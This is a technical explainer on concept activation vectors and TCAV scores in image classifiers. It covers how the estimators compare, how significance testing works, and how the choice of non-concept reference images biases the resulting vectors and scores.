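# How the choice of non-concept examples shapes concept activation vectors and opens them to adversarial attack

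## How a concept activation vector is computed and tested

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that represents a concept people have a word for, such as "striped" or "red". Been Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018, along with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a procedure that uses them to estimate whether a network's output for a class responds to the concept. In the usual example, a user wants to know whether stripes matter to an image classifier's zebra predictions. The user collects pictures of striped things, compares the network's internal activity on them with its activity on other pictures, and gets a score between 0 and 1.

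CAVs belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make trained models understandable. Many methods in the field produce heatmaps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a prediction. A heatmap can highlight a zebra's flank without showing whether the network responded to the stripes, the contrast or the animal's outline. With a CAV, the user chooses a concept to test, such as stripes, and defines it through examples. The network needs no retraining because the user can do this after it has been trained. Researchers have applied the method to skin-cancer classifiers and have used it to trace which chess concepts AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

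Computing a CAV requires both examples of the concept, such as striped pictures, and a second set of non-concept or "random" examples. The CAV is a direction that points from the network's responses to the non-concept examples toward its responses to the concept examples. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, describe the distribution of the non-concept examples as "rather arbitrary" and warn that CAVs can depend on it strongly, a factor that they say earlier work had largely overlooked.

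### From two sets of images to one direction

A neural network for classification is a chain of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. To compute a CAV, the user picks one layer and splits the network there. The lower part, f, maps an input x to that layer's activation, a vector of numbers a = f(x). The upper part, h, maps the activation to one output per class. The output for class k, written h_k, is typically the logit, the raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Activations are points in the latent space, which has one dimension for each number in the activation vector.

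The user then assembles a probe dataset from concept examples, such as photographs of striped fabric or striped walls, and a reference set of non-concept examples. Neither set needs to be large or come from the network's training data. *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for the widely used interpretability library Captum, uses 120 striped images and 120 reference images at a time. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) reports that a typical concept in Broden, a common collection of annotated concept images, has about 50 examples, while the supply of reference images is almost unlimited.

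Running all of these images through f gives two clouds of points in latent space. A linear classifier now looks for a flat boundary between them. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, write the condition as follows, with w for the weights of the classifier and b for an offset:

a · w + b > 0 for concept examples, and a · w + b ≤ 0 for reference examples.

Few real datasets satisfy this exactly; Nicolson and colleagues put the usual accuracy of such classifiers at 80 to 95 per cent. The CAV is the vector w, which is perpendicular to the boundary and by convention points to the side with the concept examples. Moving an activation along w raises the classifier's "striped" score more than an equally long step in any other direction, so researchers treat w as the direction of stripes. The classifier may be a support vector machine or a logistic regression. Some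 researchers skip the classifier and compute the CAV by subtracting the mean reference activation, μ_R, from the mean concept activation, μ_C.

### From the direction to a score

So far nothing in the procedure concerns zebras. The class enters through a derivative. For a given zebra image x, the class gradient z is the gradient of the zebra output h_k with respect to the activation at the chosen layer, so it records how the output would change if each number in the activation rose slightly. The sensitivity score combines z with the CAV:

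S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h_k(f(x) + εw) − h_k(f(x))] / ε = z · w

The middle expression is a directional derivative. It measures how much the zebra output rises or falls, per unit of step, when the activation of this image moves a tiny step towards "striped". For a smooth function it equals the inner product on the right, which takes less computation because it needs one gradient per image and a multiplication. A positive value means that adding a little stripedness to the activation raises the zebra output.

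The TCAV score condenses the sensitivity scores of a whole class into one number, the fraction of the class's inputs whose sensitivity score is positive:

TCAV score = (number of class-k inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k inputs)

As a toy example, suppose the layer outputs only two numbers, the striped images have mean activation μ_C = (5, 4), and the reference images have mean activation μ_R = (1, 1). Subtracting μ_R from μ_C gives (4, 3), and scaling this to length one gives w = (0.8, 0.6). Five zebra images have the class gradients below.

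| Zebra image | Class gradient z | Sensitivity score z · w |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| C | (−1, 2) | 0.4 |
| D | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 |
| E | (1, −2) | −0.4 |

Four of the five sensitivity scores are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign of each sensitivity enters the score, so image A counts no more than image B, although A's sensitivity is eleven times as large. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) interpret values near 1 as a mostly positive influence of the concept on the class, values near 0 as a mostly negative one, and values around 0.5 as neutral.

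The scores are more lopsided for real zebra pictures. The Captum tutorial uses 50 of them and GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. It averages gradients along a path of inputs instead of using the plain gradient, but the logic is the same. With one set of random ImageNet images as reference, the striped concept scored 1.0 in all three layers examined. With a second random set it scored 0.98, 1.0 and 0.98, which means that one zebra in fifty changed sign in two of the layers. In the middle layer, a measure of the size of the sensitivities dropped from 2.2 to 1.1 between the two reference sets while the TCAV score stayed at 1.0, so the vector can change a fair amount without altering a perfect score.

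### Encoded and used

This procedure produces two measurements, and Schnoor and colleagues relate each to a different question. The linear classifier's accuracy is evidence of whether the network encodes the concept at that layer, while the sensitivity scores, and the TCAV score computed from them, are evidence of whether the network uses the concept for its prediction.

A model can encode a concept that has little effect on a given class output. For example, a linear classifier may easily separate a zebra classifier's activations for outdoor and indoor photographs, even though moving the activation in that direction hardly changes the zebra output. A high TCAV score from an inaccurate linear classifier is more misleading. Even if the linear classifier performs no better than chance, w still has an inner product with every class gradient, so the formula still returns a TCAV score, which may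 be high. Nicolson and colleagues therefore used only CAVs whose classifiers reached at least 90 per cent accuracy on held-out images. In their experiments, accuracy tended to rise towards the later layers, although colours were easy to separate at every depth in a small network trained on synthetic shapes.

Accuracy measures only how well the layer separates the concept examples from one particular reference set. In one experiment in their 2025 paper, Schnoor and colleagues contrast the concept "blue" with Gaussian noise (images of pure static). A classifier could do well on this contrast by picking up almost anything that distinguishes a picture from static, even if the layer carries little information about colour.

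Kim and colleagues tested the TCAV score in a setting where they could roughly establish which cue a network used. They trained four networks to tell zebras, cabs and cucumbers apart, with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often a random word replaced the correct caption. A network that relies on captions should fail without them, so they used accuracy on caption-free pictures to infer which cue each network used. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the image, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high. For cucumbers, reliance on the image grew as the captions became noisier, and so did the TCAV score for the image concept. This is good evidence that the score can track which cue a network uses, at least when there are two candidate cues and both are conspicuous.

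### What goes into the reference set

There is no agreed rule for choosing the non-concept examples. Kim and colleagues mostly used random images, and most later work has followed them, but definitions of "random" vary. Wenkmann and Garreau draw reference examples uniformly from the network's training set. Nicolson and colleagues specify images sampled randomly from the network's training distribution. Schnoor and colleagues allow any inputs that lack the concept, as well as noise. The Captum tutorial samples uniformly from ImageNet but tells the user to keep the random images distinct from the striped and zebra images.

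Kim and colleagues also proposed relative CAVs, which use another concept as the reference set. For "striped", the user trains the classifier to separate striped images from dotted ones, or from a mixture of dotted and zigzagged ones. With dotted images as the reference, the vector points from dots towards stripes, and swapping the two sets reverses it. Features the two sets share tend to drop out. For example, striped and dotted textures are both close-ups of a repeating pattern that fills the frame, whereas ImageNet photographs mostly show objects in a scene. A vector from random photographs to stripes may therefore also encode "close-up of a pattern", which a vector from dots to stripes should encode much less.

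A high relative score therefore supports only the claim that shifting the activation from dots towards stripes raises the zebra output, not the broader claim that stripes matter. The score could be high even if dots lower a class's output and stripes have no effect on it.

In the original work, Kim and colleagues reported scores from relative CAVs for some of their best-known results on GoogLeNet and a second network, including the importance of red for fire engines. The Captum tutorial compares striped, zigzagged and dotted images in the same way, and striped again scores far above the other two for zebras. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, even describe TCAV as defining its vectors by contrasting each concept with the union of the others. Wenkmann and Garreau mention the option but set it aside because random samples are easier to obtain, and this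 convenience is a large part of why random photographs became the default.

### Repeated runs and the t-test

Random reference images bring chance into the result. A different draw gives a different boundary, a different w and possibly a different score; Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of a practitioner who obtains 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and who would draw opposite conclusions from the two. Kim and colleagues responded by repeating the computation. In the version that Wenkmann and Garreau describe, the user splits a pool of R random examples into s separate reference sets of R/s examples each, trains one CAV per set against the same concept examples, and averages the TCAV scores T_1, …, T_s:

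T_multi = (T_1 + … + T_s) / s

Schnoor and colleagues (2026) still describe this multi-run TCAV as the state of the art. Averaging over runs makes the score more stable.

A steady TCAV score can still be meaningless, because any direction in latent space has an inner product with the class gradients and so receives a score, even if it represents nothing. To find out what such vectors score, the user trains CAVs with one random set as the concept and another as the reference. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), which builds on TCAV, gives the expected score for random image patches as 0.5. Both sets come from the same distribution, so either is equally likely to serve as the concept, and swapping them reverses the vector. Reversing the vector turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2 (unless some sensitivities are exactly zero), so the scores average about 0.5 over many draws.

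This holds for the average but may not hold for any single vector. Nicolson and colleagues describe an extreme case in which no non-linear step follows the chosen layer. The class gradient is then identical for every input, so all the sensitivity scores share one sign and the TCAV score of any one CAV is exactly 0 or 1. Even a random vector at that layer would look like a decisive finding. They exclude such layers, but the example explains why a single score of 1.0 is weak evidence at any layer of a network.

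The t-test is the safeguard against this. It sets the difference between two averages against the scatter of the scores behind them. Nicolson and colleagues compute 30 CAVs for a concept, each with its own random set, and compare their scores with those of random-versus-random CAVs through Welch's version of the test, whose statistic is

t = (mean concept score − mean random score) / √(v_C/s_C + v_R/s_R)

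where v_C and v_R are the variances of the two groups of scores and s_C and s_R the numbers of runs. They accept a concept as meaningful when the p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance if the true averages were equal, is below 0.01. Other implementations skip the control group and test against 0.5 directly: in *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023), which applies TCAV to recordings of brain activity, the null hypothesis is that half of the examples have positive sensitivity. Nicolson and colleagues found the average random score to be very close to 0.5 in many cases, so the two versions will often agree.

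Kim and colleagues reported that the concept "dotted" received a high score for zebras in one of the middle layers of GoogLeNet, and the test correctly removed it. The remaining CAVs all showed "striped" to be the most important of the concepts.

Pfau and colleagues ran TCAV on several layers of GoogLeNet with pairs of concept and class that looked unrelated, texture for great white sharks and colour for aprons. The t-test gave a significant result in every layer, even after a correction for the number of tests. They attribute this to the test underestimating the spread of scores among meaningless vectors, and propose a permutation test instead. It shuffles the labels of the examples many times, trains a vector on each shuffled version, and counts how many of these vectors score at least as far from neutral as the real one. With enough runs, a small shift in the average score is enough to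 pass a t-test, but the permutation test requires the concept's own score to stand out from the individual scores of meaningless vectors. The permutation test reduced the rate of apparent false positives for TCAV on the shark pair from 100 to 60 per cent before correction. Some of these positives might be genuine, since nobody knows for certain that GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognises sharks, but a test that is always positive cannot be used to tell concepts apart.

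Even a perfectly calibrated test of this kind would not detect a bias caused by the choice of reference distribution. Each run draws new reference images from the same distribution, so whatever separates that distribution from the concept examples is present in every run. This makes the scores more consistent and therefore more likely to pass the t-test. The control vectors cannot reveal the problem either, because each contrasts two samples from that one distribution. Any peculiarity of the distribution cancels out of them but remains in full in the vector for "striped".

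In the toy example, the t-test can support opposite conclusions depending on the source of the reference images. If the striped images and the five zebras stay the same but the reference images come from another source, with mean activation (8, 0) instead of (1, 1), the difference of means becomes (−3, 4) and the CAV becomes (−0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity scores of images A to E are then −0.4, −1.4, 2.2, −0.2 and −2.2, and the TCAV score is 0.2. With large enough reference sets, thirty runs on the first source would all give scores near 0.8, and thirty on the second would all give scores near 0.2. The random-versus-random vectors would average 0.5 in both cases. Both results would therefore be significant, but the first would suggest that stripes favour the zebra class and the second that they count against it.

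## Ways of estimating the vector, and where the reference set enters each

The CAV in the toy example was the difference between two mean activations. Most researchers train a linear classifier instead, and some use newer methods that are faster or less sensitive to noise. These estimators can produce noticeably different vectors from the same images, but the reference set appears in all of their formulas.

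In the formulas below, a_i is the activation of example i in the probe dataset, t_i is its label (+1 for a concept example, −1 for a reference example), and n = n_C + n_R is the total number of examples.

### Support vector machines and logistic regression

A linear support vector machine (SVM), the most common choice for CAVs, finds the w and b that minimise

(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − t_i(w · a_i + b)) + λ‖w‖²

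The first term grows with each example that lies on the wrong side of the boundary, or on the right side but too close to it. The second term keeps w short, and the penalty λ sets how strongly. The solution is a weighted sum of activations in which concept examples count positively and reference examples negatively. Examples on the right side and far enough from the boundary have zero weight; the others are called support vectors.

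In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) trained SVMs on 50 concept images and 50 random reference images at a time, for 40 concepts and seven large networks. Between 79 and almost 100 per cent of the reference images were support vectors, against 52 to 88 per cent of the concept images. An SVM's vector depends only on its support vectors, so most of the reference images affected the result. With only 100 points in a space of 100,000 or more dimensions, nearly every point lies at the edge of its group. The share was higher for reference images than for concept images in all seven networks, perhaps because images that share a concept have more compact activations.

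Logistic regression maximises the probability that the model assigns to the correct labels:

Σ_concept log σ(w · a_i + b) + Σ_reference log σ(−w · a_i − b), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

The second sum runs over the reference set. Every reference example influences the result, and those that the model classifies badly influence it most.

### Difference of means and FastCAV

The difference-of-means CAV needs no classifier:

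w = μ_C − μ_R

Martin (2019), in the Cambridge master's dissertation *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compared ways of computing CAVs and recommended the difference of means, because its TCAV scores varied less and changed less when Martin removed examples or added noisy ones. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) derived the same vector by regression and named it the pattern-CAV, or PatternCAV. A classifier predicts the label t from the activation a. Pahde and colleagues instead predicted each number in the activation from the label, fitting a ≈ t w + b by least squares. If t is 1 for concept examples and 0 for reference examples, the best b is the mean reference activation, μ_R, and the best b + w is the mean concept activation, μ_C, so w = μ_C − μ_R.

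FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the mean of both sets pooled together:

w_fast = μ_C − μ_pooled, where μ_pooled = (n_C μ_C + n_R μ_R)/(n_C + n_R)

This formula seems to give the reference set a smaller role, but substituting the pooled mean shows that only the length of the vector changes:

w_fast = [(n_C + n_R)μ_C − n_C μ_C − n_R μ_R]/(n_C + n_R) = n_R/(n_R + n_C) × (μ_C − μ_R)

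For balanced sets, the factor is one half. In the toy example, with μ_C = (5, 4) and μ_R = (1, 1), the difference in means is (4, 3). With 60 images of each kind, the pooled mean is (3, 2.5) and the FastCAV is (2, 1.5), half of that difference. With 50 striped images and 150 reference images, the FastCAV is (3, 2.25), three quarters of it. The direction is the same in both cases, so the TCAV score is too.

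Schmalwasser and colleagues derived the relation as an average over draws, for balanced sets with Gaussian activations. Schnoor and colleagues pointed out that the two vectors are multiples of each other for any given probe dataset. This follows from algebra and requires no assumption about how the activations are distributed.

### Ridge regression with a large penalty

Ridge regression treats the labels as numbers to predict. Without an offset, it minimises

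(1/n) Σ (t_i − w · a_i)² + λ‖w‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (M + λI)⁻¹ (n_C μ_C − n_R μ_R)/n, where M = (1/n) Σ a_i a_iᵀ

and I is the identity matrix. For balanced sets the last factor is half the difference of means, so

w = ½ (M + λI)⁻¹ (μ_C − μ_R)

If λ is large enough, M is negligible next to λI and w is approximately (μ_C − μ_R)/(2λ). Schnoor and colleagues used this approximation to connect ridge regression with the other two estimators, and on synthetic data they found that its classification error approached theirs as λ grew.

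How large λ must be depends on the eigenvalues of M, which are the average squared sizes of the activations along a set of perpendicular axes. Ridge regression divides the component of the difference of means along each axis by e + λ, where e is that axis's eigenvalue. The result keeps the direction of the difference of means only if this divisor is nearly the same for all axes, so λ must exceed the largest eigenvalue, and by a wide margin for a close match. If λ only equals the largest eigenvalue, the component along that axis is still halved relative to the component along an axis where the activations are close to zero.

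Schnoor and colleagues illustrated the approximation with λ = √n, which is about 11 for a probe dataset of 120 images. This can be far too small for the approximation to hold. In a layer with 100,000 units and a mean activation of 0.1 in each, the mean activation vector has a squared length of 1,000, so the largest eigenvalue of M is at least 1,000. Centring the activations first removes the mean's contribution.

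The relative sizes of the two sets also matter if the model has no offset. With 50 striped and 150 reference images, the toy example gives (n_C μ_C − n_R μ_R)/n = (0.5, 0.25), so a large penalty leads to the direction (2, 1) instead of (4, 3). Fitting an offset avoids this because it is equivalent to centring the activations and labels, which makes the last factor a multiple of μ_C − μ_R for any set sizes.

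### Filters and patterns

With a small penalty, ridge regression can give a direction quite different from the difference of means. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained why for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They distinguished a filter, the set of weights that best extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. A classifier's weights are a filter, and Haufe and colleagues warned that a surgeon who read them as a map of a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

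Suppose one unit in a layer responds to both stripes and brightness, and a second unit responds only to brightness. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the stripes, so the best filter is (1, −1). This filter gives the second unit as much weight as the first, although the second carries no information about stripes. Adding stripes to an image would change only the first unit, so the pattern is (1, 0).

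Haufe and colleagues also gave an example with correlated noise. Translated into CAV terms, the concept examples have mean activation (1.5, 0) and the reference examples (−1.5, 0). Both sets have the same covariance matrix:

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The pattern is the difference of means, (3, 0), and the second unit plays no part in it. The best filter for this kind of data is Fisher's linear discriminant:

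w ∝ (Σ_C + Σ_R)⁻¹ (μ_C − μ_R)

Here the filter is a multiple of (1, 2), which gives the irrelevant unit twice the weight of the relevant one. Because the covariance is negative, noise that pushes the first unit up tends to push the second one down, so adding twice the second unit cancels much of the noise. The gap between the means stays at 3, but the variance falls from 1.02 to 0.42. With the boundary halfway between the means, the pattern direction misclassifies about 7 per cent of examples and the filter about 1 per cent.

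The filter is therefore a much better classifier than the pattern, but it points 63 degrees away from the change the concept produces in the activations. This can reverse the sign of a sensitivity score. For an image with class gradient (1, −1), a step along the pattern raises the class output, but a step along the filter, (1, 2), lowers it.

On these data, ridge regression gives a multiple of (0.15 + λ, 0.30), so increasing the penalty λ moves the vector from the filter toward the pattern. The largest eigenvalue of M is about 3.3.

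| Penalty λ | Direction of w | Angle to the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 63° |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | 45° |
| 1 | (1, 0.26) | 15° |
| 3.3 | (1, 0.09) | 5° |
| 33 | (1, 0.01) | 0.5° |

Haufe and colleagues proved that multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the data turns it back into a pattern. In this example the product is (2.67, 0), which points in the same direction as the difference of means.

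The reference set affects Fisher's filter through both its mean, μ_R, and its covariance, but affects the pattern only through its mean. Noise found only in the reference images can therefore change the direction of the filter even if it leaves μ_R unchanged.

### Tests against a known concept direction

Pahde and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in real networks by adding the concepts to images. They printed timestamps on 1 per cent of the melanoma images in a set of skin photographs, brightened 20 per cent of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated pictures of cartoon-like birds from interchangeable parts. For each test image, they computed the activation with and without the concept and took the change as the true direction.

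The measure of agreement was cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. On all three datasets, and in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image-classification network, PatternCAVs were closer to the true directions than SVM vectors. The SVM vectors separated the two sets better, as the theory predicts. Rescaling the activations before training brought the classifiers' vectors closer to the true directions, but PatternCAVs remained closer.

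This comparison suits PatternCAV, because the average of the true directions is also a difference of means. The reference set for that average is ideal, since it contains the same images without the concept. The concept and non-concept images used to compute the CAVs were also well matched, since both came from the same collection of skin photographs, X-rays or birds. Striped fabric and random ImageNet photographs, for example, would be a much poorer match. The experiments are good evidence that PatternCAV resists noise unrelated to the concept label, but they do not test it with a badly chosen reference set.

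The bird pictures also allowed a test of TCAV scores. Each of the ten classes had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a particular shape, and all other parts were random, so a network could recognise the class only by that part. The TCAV score for the part should therefore be far from 0.5. PatternCAVs gave the maximum possible average distance from 0.5 for the networks VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while the classifier-based CAVs gave smaller distances. For ResNet18, every method reached the maximum. Scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, so the distance does not show whether the sign is correct. Maps of the sensitivities show that for some wing concepts the SVM vector wrongly produced a negative total in VGG16.

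Most of the classifiers in this test were more than 90 per cent accurate on unseen images, and nearly all the TCAV scores differed significantly from 0.5 over 500 runs. So a CAV can pass both the accuracy check and the t-test and still understate how much the network relies on the concept.

Pahde and colleagues also used CAVs to make networks unlearn the timestamp. They retrained each network with an extra penalty on (z · w)², the squared sensitivity score, so that the output would stop responding to movement along the CAV. They then measured accuracy on skin photographs that all carried a timestamp.

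| Network | Uncorrected | Best classifier-based CAV | PatternCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gain is very large for VGG16 and small for two of the others. The methods hardly differed in accuracy on a real artefact, the sticking plasters visible in some of the skin photographs. Pahde and colleagues also recommend classifier weights over PatternCAV for detecting whether a concept is present, because that task depends on separating examples that contain the concept from those that don't.

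### Speed and accuracy of FastCAV

Schmalwasser and colleagues were mainly interested in computing time. FastCAV adds up n vectors of length d, so its running time grows in proportion to nd, whereas an SVM has to solve an optimisation problem. They compared the two on eight networks trained on ImageNet or adapted to it, with 60 concept images from Broden and 60 random ImageNet images per CAV. FastCAV was 46 times faster on average and up to 64 times faster at best. For EVA-02, whose penultimate layer outputs more than a million numbers, one CAV took 6 seconds with FastCAV and 252 with an SVM.

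The gain in speed came with little loss of accuracy. Averaged over layers, FastCAV separated held-out images with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.95, depending on the network, and was slightly more accurate than the SVM in six of the seven networks for which both methods finished. The filter was the far better classifier in the two-dimensional example, but that example assumed a known covariance matrix, and 120 images are far too few to estimate one in 100,000 dimensions. When Schmalwasser and colleagues tried Fisher's discriminant with the full estimated covariance, its accuracy on ResNet50 was 0.72, compared with 0.89 for FastCAV and 0.93 for ridge regression.

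Average accuracies hide some large failures. In one layer of a vision transformer, the SVM separated a concept from the reference images with 95 per cent accuracy, while FastCAV reached 55 per cent, barely better than chance. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute such cases to means that lie close together relative to the spread of the activations. The two methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8 per cent of all CAVs, and FastCAV was the better method in more than half of these.

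The average cosine similarity between FastCAV and SVM vectors was between 0.81 and 0.90, which corresponds to angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. Angles of this size are compatible with the divergence that Pahde and colleagues observed. The TCAV scores were nevertheless similar. For ladybirds in GoogLeNet, both methods ranked "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged", and FastCAV's scores usually varied less between runs.

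FastCAV's vectors also varied less across 30 redrawn reference sets. The average similarity between two vectors for the same concept was 0.60 to 0.83, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for SVM vectors, whose training algorithm adds randomness of its own. All 30 sets came from ImageNet, so these figures describe only sampling noise.

### Why no estimator removes the reference set

For balanced sets, the difference of means, FastCAV, Fisher's discriminant and ridge regression can be written as μ_C − μ_R multiplied by a matrix that depends on the estimator. If a new source of reference images shifts μ_R, the difference of means shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction. For Fisher's discriminant and ridge regression, the matrix also changes because it depends on the reference activations. SVMs and logistic regression have no closed formula, but their objectives include a term for each reference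 example.

Using the concept mean μ_C alone would not help either, because it only makes the reference implicit: μ_C is the difference of means for a reference set whose mean activation is zero. In the many layers where activations are never negative, μ_C would largely represent what striped pictures share with all other pictures.

In a test on chest X-rays, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced random X-rays in the reference set with X-rays whose reports recorded the finding in question as absent. They expected a cleaner contrast, but accuracy fell for FastCAV, the SVM and a sparse form of logistic regression. They attributed the drop to a problem with how the negative examples were sampled.

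## The mean, spread and accuracy of a vector computed from random draws

Every new draw of concept or non-concept inputs changes the CAV. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the two sets of inputs as draws from two distributions. The network turns these into two distributions of activations, and computing a CAV from draws of those activations gives a distribution of CAVs. The CAV is thus a random vector with a mean and a covariance matrix, and for some estimators both have simple formulas.

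### Mean and spread of the difference of means

From here on, μ_C, μ_R, Σ_C and Σ_R describe the distributions, while ā_C and ā_R are the average activations of the examples that the user happens to draw. The difference-of-means CAV is then w = ā_C − ā_R. A sample average has the same expected value as a single draw, so

E[w] = μ_C − μ_R

Averaging n independent draws divides their covariance matrix by n. The two samples are independent, so their covariances add, and the minus sign has no effect because reversing a vector leaves its covariance unchanged:

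Cov(w) = Σ_C/n_C + Σ_R/n_R

These two formulas are the main theoretical result of Schnoor and colleagues. They hold for any number of examples and do not require the distributions to be Gaussian.

In the toy example, the mean CAV is (4, 3), which has length 5. Suppose the two numbers in an activation vary independently, each with variance 4 in both groups. The table gives the variance of each coordinate of the CAV. The last column converts one standard deviation of sideways error into an angle.

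| Concept examples | Reference examples | Concept term | Reference term | Total variance | Typical angle to the mean CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 4.6° |
| 50 | 500 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.088 | 3.4° |
| 50 | unlimited | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 3.2° |
| 500 | 500 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 1.4° |

With 50 examples of each kind, the two terms are equal. Using ten times as many reference images reduces the total by only 45 per cent. The concept term then makes up 91 per cent of the total, so adding more reference images hardly reduces it further. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues give Σ_C/n_C as the total's limit when the number of concept examples is fixed, so only more concept examples can lower that limit.

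Reference photographs of many different subjects probably vary more than photographs of stripes. If the reference activations had four times the variance of the concept activations, then with 50 concept examples the reference term would make up 80 per cent of the total with 50 reference examples and 29 per cent with 500. Enlarging the reference set would then reduce the total by more, but the concept term would still set the same lower limit.

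Comparing variances can mislead if the length of the vector also changes. FastCAV's covariance contains the square of its scaling factor, n_R/(n_R + n_C). In the toy example, going from 50 to 500 reference images raises the variance per coordinate from 0.04 to 0.073. The direction still becomes steadier because the vector's length grows from 2.5 to about 4.5.

The errors are small in this example because the layer has only two units. Each further unit adds noise, even if it has nothing to do with stripes. Suppose the layer has 998 more units, all with variance 4 and the same mean in both groups. With 50 examples of each kind, the noise in the CAV has an expected squared length of 1,000 × 0.16 = 160, while the mean CAV has a squared length of 25. A typical CAV then lies about 68 degrees from the mean CAV.

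Real layers are less extreme because their units are correlated. In repeated FastCAV runs by Schmalwasser and colleagues, pairs of vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to 0.83. The noise in two independent runs is nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, so the similarity is roughly S/(S + V), where S is the squared length of the part the vectors share and V is the expected squared length of the noise. At similarities of 0.60 and 0.83, V is about 67 and 20 per cent of S. Ten times as many reference images should raise the similarities to about 0.94 and 0.98.

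### Predicting the error rate

The same approach predicts how accurately a CAV separates new examples. The classifier computes the score w · a for a test activation a and compares it with a threshold η. Let w̄ be the mean CAV and e the deviation of the actual CAV from it, and let u be the deviation of the test activation from its group's mean μ. Then

w · a = w̄ · μ + w̄ · u + e · μ + e · u

If the test example played no part in computing w, the last three terms average zero and are uncorrelated with one another. The score therefore has mean and variance

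m = w̄ · μ

σ² = w̄ᵀΣw̄ + μᵀΣ_wμ + tr(Σ_wΣ)

where Σ is the covariance of the group, Σ_w is the covariance of the CAV, and tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term w̄ᵀΣw̄ is the spread of the test examples along the mean CAV. The other two terms exist only because the CAV is noisy.

If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, these two means and two variances determine the error rate:

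error = p_R × P(reference score > η) + p_C × P(concept score < η)

where p_R and p_C are the shares of the two groups among the test examples. The best threshold lies between the means, where the two bell curves, weighted by these shares, cross. For the difference of means, all the ingredients follow from μ_C, μ_R, Σ_C and Σ_R, so a user can predict the accuracy of a CAV without training a classifier.

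In the toy example, with the origin midway between the two means and equal numbers of test examples from both groups, a CAV without noise would misclassify 10.6 per cent of examples. With 50 examples of each kind, the predicted error is 10.8 per cent, so the noise hardly matters. In the version with 1,000 units, the trace term rises from about 1 to 640 and the error rises to 32 per cent. Increasing the number of reference images to 500 lowers the error to 28 per cent, and using 500 of both kinds lowers it to 16 per cent. Accuracy can therefore be low because the user had too few examples, even if the network encodes the concept well.

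The choice of origin matters because the formula assumes one threshold for all draws. In a layer whose activations are never negative, the means of both groups have a large shared component, so a small change in w shifts all the scores together and inflates μᵀΣ_wμ. Setting a new threshold for each CAV usually gives higher accuracy than the formula predicts, unless the activations are centred first.

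### The concentration assumption

The formulas for m and σ² do not require normal scores, but the error rate does. To justify this step, Schnoor and colleagues assume that the activations are concentrated. Take any function φ that turns an activation into one number and never changes by more than the distance between its inputs. The assumption is that

P(|φ(a) − E[φ(a)]| ≥ t) ≤ C e^(−(t/s)^q) for all t > 0

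with positive constants C, s and q that do not depend on the number of units. Any such measurement then stays close to its average, however large the layer is. Known versions of the central limit theorem imply that projections of concentrated vectors are approximately normal.

Gaussian noise meets the condition, and so does the result of any transformation of it that can stretch distances only by a limited factor, including the output of an image generator that starts from Gaussian noise. The layers of a neural network also stretch distances only by a limited factor, so concentrated inputs produce concentrated activations. However, that limit may be very loose in a deep network, and photographs do not obviously meet the condition. For example, if half the reference images were landscapes and half were faces, their scores could easily form two separate humps.

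### Checks on synthetic data and two networks

Schnoor and colleagues compared predicted and observed results in three settings. The simplest was a Gaussian mixture, in which both groups are normally distributed by construction. The predicted error rates were accurate for ridge regression over a range of penalties, and for the difference of means and FastCAV.

They also trained a small network with three hidden layers to classify artificial time series of the form

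y(t) = A sin(2πft) + Tt + noise

Classes differed in whether the amplitude A, the frequency f and the trend T were high or low. The concept was "high frequency", and the reference set was Gaussian noise fed into the network. With ridge regression, the predicted errors again followed the observed ones at each layer as the penalty changed.

The most realistic test used ResNet-18, an image classifier, with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The concept was "blue" and the reference set was again Gaussian noise. This comparison used whole distributions instead of error rates, and histograms of the test scores closely matched the predicted bell curves in different layers.

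These results support the normal approximation for trained networks, but the conditions were favourable because the reference inputs in both networks were Gaussian noise, for which concentration is certain. Random photographs, the usual choice, would be a harder test.

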